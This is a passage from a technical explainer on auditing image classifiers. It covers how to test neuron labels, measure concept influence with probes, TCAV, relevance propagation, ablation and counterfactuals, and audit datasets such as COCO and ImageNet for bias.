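| ResNet-50, ImageNet | AUC | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| | Correlation | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | AUC | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| | Correlation | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | AUC | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
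| | Correlation | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.064 |

LINE has the highest AUC in every row, but the comparison favours it. LINE chooses the label whose SDXL pictures activate the unit most, and CoSy then measures how strongly generated pictures of the label activate the unit, so a high score is unsurprising. On correlation, which uses real images, LINE still leads for the ImageNet model, but Describe-and-Dissect scores higher on both Places365 models. Scores differ a lot between units compared with these gaps between methods, so the order on Places365 is uncertain.

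The benchmark's scores also vary between studies. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Kopf and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.96 for INVERT and 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, using 50 units. LINE's figures for the same two methods are 0.08 lower, a gap nearly as large as LINE's lead over them. *LINE* notes that AUC often saturates, which is another reason not to give much weight to differences near the top of the scale.

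Kopf and colleagues had already warned that INVERT might do well on CoSy because it chooses labels by optimising AUC. A method's rank seems to depend a good deal on how closely the test matches the method's objective.

### Labels that have passed a filter

The select-hypothesize-verify method of Ji and colleagues tests each concept it proposes as a name for a unit. For each unit, it finds the activation level that only 1% of the probe images exceed. It then generates pictures of the proposed concept and computes the activation rate, which is the share of those pictures that activate the unit above this level. It discards concepts with a low rate.

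For a ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, but the two averages are not comparable because Ji and colleagues discard every hypothesized label that scores below the initial mean and then recompute the mean from the rest. If four labels scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the mean would be 0.55, and discarding the last two would raise it to 0.85 without improving any label. Without this verification step, their method averaged 73%. This is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect's 58% and still a clear improvement, though this version also leaves out units that lack a distinct response.

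Their method and CLIP-Dissect did almost equally well on output units, where the right name is known. When both used the same word list, the CLIP similarity between the proposed and true names was 0.791 for their method and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect.

The activation rate is a form of precision, so it too would favour "dalmatian". It is useful for rejecting labels that are simply wrong, but this is harder when the generator depicts the subject poorly. For a network trained on satellite images, the average rate was 75%, compared with 84% for one trained on Places365, and the generated pictures looked visibly different from real aerial views. The rate for CLIP-Dissect's labels dropped further, from 57% to 43%.

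An auditor who uses this kind of filter should report how many units lost their labels. A high average over the remaining units is of little use if most of the units that matter to a decision lost theirs.

### Asking people about more than the top images

Until 2025, human studies of labels had measured recall or something close to it, according to Oikarinen and colleagues. Computing the correlation properly was too expensive, because raters would have to say whether each image in the probe dataset shows the concept. With three raters for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, evaluating one label on one unit would cost about $600.

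In their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues brought this down to 72 cents, mostly by choosing the images well. In the example, a random sample of 90 images would contain about two dogs on average, and usually no dalmatians. The software is therefore more likely to draw an image the further the unit's activation is from its average and the further SigLIP's estimate for the concept is from its own average. It then weights the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. If an image was ten times as likely to be picked as in a random draw, its answer counts one tenth as much. This sampling method reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the images.

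The other problem was that raters answered wrongly about 13% of the time, by the researchers' estimate. When a concept is rare, this makes most of the positive answers wrong. If 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, raters would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark nearly 6,500 others. The study therefore uses Bayes' rule to combine the answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. When two raters both say yes, the odds rise by a factor of (0.87/0.13)², or about 45. This raises a prior of 1% to only 31%, and a prior of 50% to 98%. Using SigLIP to set a separate prior for each image cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

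The study covered 100 units in each of two ImageNet models, with five methods, two raters and 90 images per label. It cost $720, and the researchers estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without the two savings. The table gives the average correlations, first with the same 1% prior for every image and then with SigLIP's priors.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | Average |
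|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × "dog" + 2 × "cat", though here it could use only one concept. It came first in all four columns. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is because it fits the whole range of activations, while the other methods concentrate on the highest ones. They suspect that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use language models, produce labels that are too specific for the lower activations and that vary more in quality from unit to unit.

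One reason for caution about the ranking is that the two leading methods come from the research group that ran the study. Another is that the winning version of Linear Explanations learns its labels from SigLIP, which the study also used to choose the images and supply one set of priors, although this version still leads with the fixed prior. The study also used the ImageNet validation set both for naming (except where a method required its own dataset) and for testing, whereas *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends testing labels on images that were not used to produce them.

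I would put more weight on the size of the numbers than on their order.

The best method averages about 0.2, so a one-phrase label accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rating errors lower the figure somewhat, and longer descriptions score higher. In an automatic version of the test, Linear Explanations reached 0.29 on the ResNet-50 with about four dataset labels per unit and 0.18 with one. Even so, an auditor should expect a typical label to describe a tendency of the unit, not its full behaviour. The raters were laypeople, so the results are weak evidence about labels that need expert knowledge, such as labels for skin lesions.

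### Controls with a random network

A naming method can produce sensible words simply because the probe images contain recognizable things, regardless of what the network has learned. To check for this, Yang and colleagues applied LaViSE to a ResNet-50 with random weights. Recall is the LaViSE measure used in the earlier comparison of layers.

| Network | Top 5 words | Top 10 words | Top 20 words |
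|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.226 | 0.302 | 0.373 |
| Random weights | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.034 |

Recall falls by about 90% for twenty words and by more for five. LaViSE's words therefore depend on what the network learned, but this control tests only the layer as a whole.

An auditor can test individual names by shuffling the labels and scoring each unit with both its own label and labels from other units in the layer. Kopf and colleagues made a similar comparison using random class names. If "grass" fits fifty other units as well as the unit it was assigned to, the label may be true, but it does not distinguish that unit.

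Such controls take little effort to run. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well on interpretability as normal ones, which is a good reason never to skip these controls.

### Changing the images

A good score cannot make up for a poor probe dataset. Suppose the only dogs in the collection were the 200 dalmatians. "Dog" and "dalmatian" would then apply to the same images, so no formula could separate them. Both would have an IoU of 200/250, or 0.80, which is higher than the 0.73 that "dog" got on the fuller collection.

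Better metrics will therefore not fix the problem Ramaswamy and colleagues found, that different probe datasets give very different explanations of one model. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a similar case in BERT, an early language model. Its neurons seemed to have a clear meaning when researchers looked at the top activations on one dataset, but seemed to do something completely different on another. Oikarinen and colleagues think that looking only at top activations was partly to blame, which is plausible, but the dalmatian example shows that the choice of images can mislead on its own. The remedy is to repeat the test on a second set of images, ideally one close to those the model handles in use.

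One can also test a name by altering a single image. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that report concepts such as lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in photographs of the retina. It perturbs regions of a photograph and records how each concept's score changes. It then fits a simpler model that predicts the change in score from the regions perturbed, giving more weight to altered versions that stay close to the original. If the score for "vessel" depends mainly on regions without vessels, the concept is suspect.

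The ConceptSMILE study compared concepts from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, with concepts from a vision-language model. MedSAM's concepts matched the right regions better, but the vision-language model's were more faithful for vessels and more stable under some image artefacts, so neither was more reliable throughout. The simpler model reproduced most of the variation in MedSAM's concept scores (R² = 0.85), but it could do so even if those scores depended on the wrong part of the eye. ConceptSMILE tests concept outputs rather than the labels of hidden units, but the same kind of perturbation also works on a unit's activation.

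### A minimum set of tests

These six tests seem like the minimum for a label that an audit will rely on. The first two need only a list of which images show the concept, which a vision-language model can draft and a person can spot-check.

| Test | How a failure shows |
|---|---|
| Compute the correlation or IoU over the whole activation range, on images that played no part in the naming | The score is close to that of labels taken from other units |
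| Score one broader and one narrower rival, such as "animal" and "dalmatian" for "dog" | A rival scores higher |
| Collect or generate new pictures of the concept | The unit responds no more strongly than to control images |
| Edit the concept out of active images and leave the background | The activation hardly falls, so the unit was responding to something else |
| Repeat the naming on a network with random weights | The labels score about as well as before |
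| Repeat the first test on a second probe dataset from the model's own domain | A different label wins, or the activations are far weaker on one collection than on the other |

Published averages depend on the model, the images and the source of the concept list, so they can't be used as a pass mark. Comparing a label with alternative and shuffled labels is more informative than any fixed cutoff. If a broader or narrower label does better, the auditor can switch to it and test again on new images. If no label does better than the shuffled ones, the auditor should leave the unit unnamed and show its images instead.

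## Measuring which concepts a decision uses

A filter can pass every test for the name "grass" and still have no influence on the score for "golf ball". For example, each class score in a ResNet-50 is a weighted sum of the average activations of the filters in the last block. If the grass filter's weight for "golf ball" is zero, it can respond to every lawn without changing that score. In earlier layers, many calculations lie between a filter and the score, so an auditor has to measure the filter's influence. Several measures exist, and they can give different results for the same filter.

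### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that detects a concept from a layer's activations. The auditor runs images with and without grass through the target model, then fits one weight per filter so that the weighted sum of the filters' activations is high for grass. If the probe sorts new images correctly, the layer contains information about grass. The images must be new because, with 2,048 filters and a few hundred photographs, a linear classifier can nearly always separate its training images perfectly, even if the "grass" labels are random.

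*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* used the accuracy of such classifiers to estimate where in a network concepts appear. Accuracy for colours was high in every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose towards the output. A probe's accuracy does not depend on the class scores, so Dreyer and colleagues treat probes as evidence that a model encodes a concept and use other methods to test whether it uses the concept.

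### TCAV

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", comes from the same paper and connects a probe to the class score. The auditor trains a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for random pictures. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, form a vector v that points towards "more striped". For a picture x, the sensitivity of class k to the concept is

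S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the layer's activations and ∇h_k is the gradient of the class score, taken before softmax. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards stripes raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this happens:

TCAV = (pictures of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all pictures of class k).

Suppose a layer has two filters and v = (0.6, 0.8).

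| Zebra picture | Gradient of the "zebra" score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.12 + 0.32 = 0.20 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Only the sign counts, so the score would still be 0.75 if the positive values were all 0.001. TCAV measures how consistently a concept raises the class score, not by how much. It isn't very informative at the output of a ResNet-50's last block, because the gradient there is the same for every picture and a single run can only give a score of 0 or 1.

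Even pictures with nothing in common yield a direction. The researchers therefore retrain the vector, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. A meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so they use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This test rejected a high score for "dotted" in one layer for zebras.

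A small effect can pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 500 runs has a standard error of 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 passes easily. The runs also share the same concept pictures. If every picture of stripes shows a zebra, v may represent "zebra" instead of "stripes" in all 500 runs.

The researchers checked TCAV against a roughly known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, using a different rate of wrong captions for each network. Accuracy on pictures without captions indicated what each network relied on. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture. TCAV scores followed both patterns, whereas crowd workers could not reliably tell from heatmaps what these networks relied on. This is encouraging,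 though a caption is much easier to separate from a cab than dimples are from a golf ball's outline.

The researchers also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the TCAV result suggests a plausible cause.

### Dividing a score among units

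Concept relevance propagation (CRP) starts from one picture's class score and divides it among the units that produced it. Each unit then passes its share, called relevance, to the units below it in proportion to their contributions. If z(i, j) is the activation of unit i times its weight into unit j, the basic rule is

R(i ← j) = R(j) · z(i, j) / Σ z(i′, j), summed over all units i′ that feed unit j.

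The fractions add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property is called conservation.

Suppose a picture scores 10 for "golf ball" and three units produce the whole score.

| Unit | Activation × weight | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Dimples | 2.5 × 2 | 5 |
| Grass | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| Round outline | 1 × 2 | 2 |

To examine the grass, the software sets the relevance of the other two units to zero and passes down only the grass unit's relevance of 3. If one unit in the layer below supplied two thirds of the grass unit's activation, it receives 2, and the others share the remaining 1. Repeating this down to the pixels gives a heatmap for grass alone. The heatmaps for the three units add up to the ordinary heatmap for "golf ball", so CRP can separate the dimples from the outline even where they occupy the same pixels.

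*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* assumes, for simplicity, that each filter represents exactly one concept. If the grass unit also responds to wheels, its name alone will not show whether the 3 points came from grass or wheels. Conservation guarantees only that the shares add up to the score. In this last layer, removing the grass unit would lower the score from 10 to 7, but in earlier layers a unit's relevance can differ greatly from the effect of removing it.

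### Switching units off

Ablation directly measures a unit's effect on a class score. The auditor sets the unit's activation to zero, runs the rest of the network and records how much the score changes. This method can miss a concept that several units encode.

Suppose filters A and B both respond to grass, with activations of 0.9 and 0.8, and the class score equals whichever is larger.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
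|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score | 1 | 0 |
| Relevance | 0.9 | 0 |
| Drop in the score after ablating this filter alone | 0.1 | 0 |

Ablating both filters lowers the score by 0.9. An auditor who ablates them one at a time would conclude that grass hardly matters, although the entire score depends on it. Relevance correctly attributes the score to filter A, but doesn't show that B would compensate if a developer removed A.

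The remedy is to ablate similar units together. The positions that Dreyer and colleagues give units in CLIP's space can help to find them, since duplicates should lie close to each other. Ablating random groups of the same size is a useful comparison, because removing enough filters will damage any network. Zero may be an unusual value for a unit that is always somewhat active, especially in transformers, so an auditor should also check whether replacing the activation with its average gives a similar result.

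### Changing the picture

A counterfactual image is a picture altered to show how the classifier's output would differ if, say, the lawn were sand. This approach needs no assumption about which units encode the lawn, but the edit must change only the intended attribute, and someone has to think of attributes worth changing.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, had software find the attributes. Their study at Google had four stages:

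1. They trained a classifier for a medical task and continued only if its AUC was about 0.8 or higher.
2. They trained StylEx, an image generator that recreates a picture from a list of adjustable numbers. Training favoured images that looked like the original and produced a similar response in the classifier, so the numbers had to capture details that matter to the classifier.
3. Software raised and lowered each number separately. It selected numbers that often changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15, and discarded those whose effects went in opposite directions.
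4. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers looked at the altered images, described each attribute and suggested why it might help the classifier.

They applied this to eight tasks, using photographs of the retina, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. These are some of the results:

| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
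| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Confounding with sex |
| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margins | Possibly a gland disease |
| High blood sugar | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Sicker patients had left the screening programme |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left ventricle | Known sign |
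| Abnormal chest X-ray | Different exposure | Portable machines, often used for sicker patients |

The known signs suggest that the method works. Eyeliner is probably a shortcut, since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also made the classifier more likely to predict "female". The direction of the exposure effect in the X-rays is unclear, because the paper's results section links darker, over-exposed images to "abnormal", while its abstract and discussion refer to underexposure.

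These edits are experiments on the classifier, so they are good evidence about what changes its output, provided the generator changed nothing else. They are not evidence about what causes disease, and Lang and colleagues say they did not design the method to establish causes.

The panel's explanations are also only hypotheses. The corneal ring usually becomes more common with age, as does high blood sugar, so the panel had expected the opposite effect. The effects of visible blood vessels behind the retina on predictions of sex, and of collarbone height on predictions of race, were also unexpected. The panel suggested that the dataset might be responsible for all three. This may be right, but experts can often find a plausible reason for an effect in either direction, so each explanation needs to be tested separately.

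For some attributes, the experts could see a change but not describe it. StylEx also works best on standardised images. Lang and colleagues warn that it can perform poorly on dermatology photographs, which vary in background, angle and lighting.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used a different kind of generator to audit five dermatology classifiers: two academic models, two smartphone apps and one model that imitated the winner of a melanoma competition. For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on ordinary clinical photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

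For each picture, the generator produced one version that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, avoids attributing to the classifier changes that the generator makes to every picture. The researchers removed images that had visible defects or failed to produce the intended prediction. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs in random order and without identifying information. They judged which image looked more like melanoma and recorded how the two differed.

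Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for every classifier on both collections. It usually made a melanoma prediction more likely, which matches how dermatologists judge lesions. The one exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier, on dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on. Some classifiers also responded to the texture of the skin around the lesion and to the photograph's colour balance, which are less defensible grounds for a diagnosis.

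How often an attribute appeared is only a rough guide to its influence. DeGrave and colleagues note that the frequency also depends on how many pictures the attribute could apply to, on the generator and on what dermatologists can see. The two pictures in a pair may also differ in several ways, so this design doesn't isolate the effect of a single attribute, which StylEx tries to do. But colour balance is simple to test separately, because an auditor can adjust it in real photographs without a generator.

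### The smallest set of concepts that matters

Ablating one concept at a time fails when several concepts can each support the same prediction. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead look for sets of concepts from a list. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts on the list are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction while all the other concepts remain. Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within them also qualifies.

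Suppose a classifier predicts "ship" if it detects a boat, or if it detects both sea and a harbour. For a picture containing all three, the abductive explanations are {boat} and {sea, harbour}, and the contrastive ones are {boat, sea} and {boat, harbour}. Erasing any single concept leaves the prediction unchanged, so ablating one concept at a time would make all three seem irrelevant.

To erase a concept, the software translates the model's activations into CLIP's space, where a text such as "harbour" supplies the concept's direction. For a single direction c of length 1, one of the erasure methods changes the representation z to

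z′ = z − (c · z)c.

This removes the component of z along c. The software then translates the result back and runs the rest of the target model.

Checking an abductive explanation by its definition means testing every combination of keeping or erasing the concepts outside it. To confirm that {boat} is enough, the software must try all four combinations for the sea and the harbour. With 300 concepts and an explanation of ten, there are 2²⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to try.

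Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction from the original class to another. So if the model still predicts "ship" with every concept except "boat" erased, no other combination needs checking. The assumption would fail if, for example, restoring "runway" changed the prediction to "aeroplane".

This reduces each check to one run of the model, but there are still 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, so the researchers limit the search. One of their programs tries only sets of one or two concepts, which leaves 45,150 candidates. Another uses the fact that every contrastive explanation shares at least one concept with every abductive one, and stops after 250 rounds.

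They also tested the assumption. They took common abductive explanations, which are sets of concepts that supposedly guarantee a prediction, restored up to ten random concepts one by one, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. It did in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, depending on the model and the predictions they were explaining.

Contrastive explanations are safer because the software has erased the set and seen the prediction change. Canizales and colleagues prove that the definition of a minimal contrastive set does not depend on monotonicity, but their proof doesn't fully cover the search for one. Two of the three programs shrink a set by removing concepts one at a time. Without monotonicity, they can stop too early, because a set that no longer changes the prediction after losing either of two concepts may still change it after losing both.

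Both kinds of explanation depend on the list of concepts. Anything not on the list stays in the representation, so "boat is enough" means that a boat and everything unlisted are enough. The erasure is also imperfect. With VGG19, an older convolutional network, one erasure method often changed the prediction before erasing anything, and the researchers stopped using it for that network.

In the four sets of predictions the researchers report in most detail, such as cars that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, five or fewer explanations covered all the images for at least one erasure method. So few explanations would be practical to read, but the researchers had already excluded images for which some erasure method changed the prediction even with every listed concept kept. Some explanations were also odd, such as one of the most common for ships, which combined "boat", "sea" and "wreck" with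 "sausage". The classifier may respond to long, rounded shapes, or CLIP's direction for "sausage" may represent something else in these images. An auditor should test this label, like any other, before calling the direction a shortcut.

### Which measure to use

| Claim | Suitable measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes grass | Linear probe | Accuracy on new images |
| More grass tends to raise the "golf ball" score | TCAV, before the last block | Whether the concept pictures share anything besides grass |
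| The grass unit contributed 3 of the 10 points for this picture | CRP | Whether the unit is polysemantic |
| The score depends on these units | Ablation, singly and in groups | Duplicates, and the effect of ablating random units |
| Replacing the lawn with sand changes the output | Counterfactual images | Whether the edit changed anything else |
| Erasing grass and sky together overturns the prediction | Contrastive explanation | Whether the erasure altered other concepts |
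| Dimples and grass are enough for the prediction | Abductive explanation | Whether it survives when other concepts return |

A well-controlled counterfactual is usually the most convincing way to test a suspected shortcut, and it requires only the model's outputs. CRP takes less work and can help decide which concepts to edit. If a unit has high relevance but ablating it changes little, the auditor should look for other units that duplicate it. If a probe detects grass reliably but replacing the lawn in many pictures never changes a class's score, the model probably encodes grass without using it for that class.

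## Auditing an image dataset for bias

An auditor who finds that a model's score for "golf ball" depends on grass still has to check how often golf balls appear on grass in the training images. Few image datasets have labels for grass, so the auditor has to use a network to label it.

To audit image datasets for bias, Yang and colleagues used LaViSE to compare groups of images, and Choi and Lim used ConceptScope to find what tends to appear in the images of each class besides the class itself.

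### Men and women in COCO

The gender analysis of COCO has five steps:

1. Yang and colleagues split the images by gender, using annotations from an earlier study.
2. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell the two groups apart. Gender was the only label it received.
3. LaViSE named the filters in the last convolutional layer.
4. For each filter, they counted the images in each group whose highest activation passed the filter's threshold, a level that only 0.5% of its activations exceed.
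5. They compared the percentages for the two groups and listed the filters with the largest differences.

Two of the concepts on the list, "food" and "white", are not among COCO's categories, so counting the existing labels would have missed them. For the "white" filter, the images matter as much as the word. The filter fired both on baseball players and on other people, and LaViSE's other words for it included "baseball" and "sleeve", so much of its gender gap may come from baseball uniforms.

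To check the method, Yang and colleagues turned to the categories that COCO does annotate. For each one, they computed the share of images that show men, leaving out images that show both men and women:

r = N_men / (N_men + N_women).

They computed the same ratio from the images that passed each filter's threshold, averaged it over all filters with the same name, and paired each name with a category, such as "tennis" with "tennis racket". The two sets of ratios were highly correlated, which is good evidence that the filters put concepts in roughly the right order, from mostly women to mostly men. The correlation is weaker evidence about the size of each bias, because the filters' ratios could all be 0.1 too high and correlate just as well. The check also can't cover concepts that have no annotations, such as "food" and "white", and finding these concepts is the main reason to use the method.

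### Counts and rates

The main analysis compares percentages, but the check uses raw counts. These can give different results when the groups have different numbers of images, as with men and women in COCO. For example, if a filter fires on 300 of 10,000 images of men and 100 of 5,000 images of women, the count for men is three times as high, but the percentage is only 1.5 times as high (3% versus 2%).

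| | Men | Women | Men / (men + women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.67 |
| Images on which the filter fires | 300 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Rate | 3% | 2% | 0.60 |

The raw ratio of 0.75 is the fraction of images that show a man, out of those the filter fires on. A model trained on the collection could learn to guess "man" whenever the concept appears and would be right three times out of four, compared with two times out of three if it guessed "man" for every image.

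The ratio of rates, 0.60, shows whether the concept is more common in pictures of men than in pictures of women, regardless of group size. Its neutral value is 0.5, while the neutral value for the raw ratio here is 0.67. Yang and colleagues treat any raw ratio above 0.5 as a bias towards men. By that standard, a concept found in exactly 2% of each group, or 200 images of men and 100 of women, would count as biased only because the collection has fewer images of women. An auditor should report both ratios and the group sizes.

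Neither ratio depends on how many images contain the concept, and the filter counts estimate that number poorly. Every filter passes its threshold at about 0.5% of positions. On a 7 by 7 grid, those positions could be one cell in each of 24.5% of the images or every cell in 0.5% of them. The count of 400 images in the example is therefore not an estimate of how many images show food. Comparing the same filter across two groups is safer because the threshold is the same for both.

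### Reasons to doubt a difference

A classifier trained to separate men from women will develop filters for features that distinguish the two groups, and is unlikely to keep filters for features equally common in both. The resulting list of filters shows where the groups differ most but not how similar they are overall. The classifier may also pick up accidental differences in its training images, so it is better to count activations on images held out from training and to repeat the whole procedure with shuffled gender labels. If the shuffled run produces similar gaps in activation between the groups, the original gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. Training a network for another task, such as ImageNet classification, would not push it to exaggerate gender differences, though the network might lack a filter for the relevant concept.

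Testing many filters also produces false positives. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 filters, so at the usual 5% significance level about 26 would show a "significant" difference by chance alone. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, raises the threshold to about 3.9 standard errors. The gap between 3% and 2% in the example is about 3.6 standard errors, so it falls short. The correction is stricter than necessary when many filters respond to the same things. An auditor could instead treat the listed differences as hypotheses and test the interesting ones on new images.

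The gender labels are also judgements that someone made about strangers in photographs, presumably from appearance and context, and the two labels "man" and "woman" can't describe everyone. If annotators tended to label an indistinct figure in a baseball helmet as a man, part of the link between baseball and men would come from the annotation. The check against COCO's categories would not reveal this, because both sets of ratios use the same gender labels. A second group of annotators could label cropped figures without their surroundings to roughly estimate the size of the effect.

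A real difference in the data is not necessarily a fault. A dataset may show more men than women playing baseball because more men play it where the photographs were taken. This difference is still a problem for a developer who wants a model to recognise players of either gender equally well.

### What politicians post

The study of politicians' Facebook photographs is closer to how a social scientist might use the method, because nobody had labelled what the pictures showed. Yang and colleagues compared the photographs by the politicians' gender and party. Men tended to post pictures of large crowds, while women posted more pictures of "signs", meaning the placards people carry at demonstrations.

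The researchers connect crowds with competence and popularity, and signs with trustworthiness and an interest in social welfare and minority groups. These associations come from earlier work in political communication, and counting images does not test them. Party might also explain part of the gender gap. If the women in the sample were more often Democrats, and Democrats posted more pictures of demonstrations, women would post more signs even if gender made no difference within either party. A few candidates who post constantly could also account for much of a total. Comparing men and women within each party, and giving each politician equal weight, would address both problems.

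This study had no annotations to check the filters against. Two people could quickly label a few hundred random photographs from each group for crowds and signs, which would still take much less time than coding 80,000 pictures by hand.

### Target, context and bias concepts

ConceptScope starts from class labels. Its concepts are the features of the sparse autoencoder that Choi and Lim trained on CLIP, and GPT-4o names each one from its five top images, at a total cost of about $7. The names are only for human readers and play no part in the calculations. For each class, the software sorts the concepts into three types:

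- Target concepts are essential for recognising the class, such as the shell and head of a sea turtle.
- Context concepts appear with the class but are not essential, such as a beach or open water.
- Bias concepts are context concepts that appear with the class disproportionately often.

To decide whether a concept is a target, the software hides the region where the concept is active, then does the reverse and hides everything else. Let P be the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the picture and its vector for the class name. For concept c,

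necessity = average of P(whole picture) / P(picture without c)

sufficiency = average of P(only c) / P(whole picture).

The alignment score is the mean of necessity and sufficiency. Choi and Lim illustrate this with ImageNet's "freight car" class. Hiding the region for "freight train" lowers the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and keeping only that region raises it to 0.27. Necessity is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, sufficiency is 0.27/0.25 = 1.08, and the alignment score is about 1.17. Hiding the railway tracks makes almost no difference, while keeping only the tracks lowers the similarity. If it fell to 0.19, the tracks would score (1.00 + 0.76)/2 = 0.88. Colourful graffiti gives similar results, so both are context.

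A concept counts as a target if its alignment score is at least α standard deviations above the mean for the class. Choi and Lim chose α by how cleanly it split the scores into two clusters. An α of 0 worked best on average across six datasets, though 1 was slightly better for ImageNet. The software calculates these scores only for the 20 strongest concepts in each class, using 128 images.

To find bias concepts, the method averages each context concept's activation over all images of the class. A context concept counts as a bias concept if its average is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. Leatherback turtles spend nearly all their lives at sea, but about 75% of the images in ImageNet's leatherback turtle class show a beach and only 15% were taken under water, presumably because turtles are easier to photograph on beaches.

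The bias threshold is relative to the other concepts in a class, so a concept can count as a bias when its activation is barely higher than the rest. Suppose a class has five context concepts with average activations of 0.050, 0.050, 0.050, 0.050 and 0.052. The mean is 0.0504 and the standard deviation is 0.0008, which puts the threshold at 0.0512, and the fifth concept passes it. Choi and Lim's average of 2.45 bias concepts per class is therefore partly a result of the rule. The rule also doesn't compare a class with other classes, so if indoor lighting were common in every class, it could count as a bias for all of them without helping a model to tell them apart. Choi and Lim remove the worst cases by discarding features that are very active across the whole of ImageNet. An auditor could also compare each concept's rate inside the class with its rate outside it, much as Yang and colleagues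 did for men and women.

### How accurate ConceptScope is

Choi and Lim tested whether individual autoencoder features can detect properties that people had annotated in six datasets. For comparison, they had two vision-language models caption the images and a language model judge whether each caption implied the property. The table gives F1 scores.

| Property | Dataset | Autoencoder | LLaVA-NeXT captions | BLIP-2 captions |
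|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Caltech101 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Textures | DTD | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Backgrounds | Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Facial attributes | CelebA | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Emotions | RAF-DB | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Actions | Stanford40 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Average | | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The autoencoder does best except on actions, but it had an advantage over the captions. For each property, the researchers used annotated training images to pick the feature that detected it best and to set the cutoff, while the captions got no such tuning. An auditor with an unlabelled collection could not tune the features this way, so the scores show that a suitable feature usually exists but not that an auditor would find it.

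The ConceptScope paper also tests whether the method finds deliberately planted biases. In Waterbirds, ConceptScope ranked the test images by how strongly they activated each bias concept, and all of the top ten contained the right background. Two earlier methods also scored 100% on Waterbirds, so this test is too easy to separate the three. On NICO++, a harder dataset with several levels of bias, ConceptScope scored 73–74%, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method. Ten images per concept are enough to identify a bias but give little information about how common it is.

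In image datasets without annotated biases, the method linked necklaces with mannequins, the class "bridegroom" with East Asian settings, and "ice skating rink" with New York City. These links look plausible, and anyone can check them by looking at the images.

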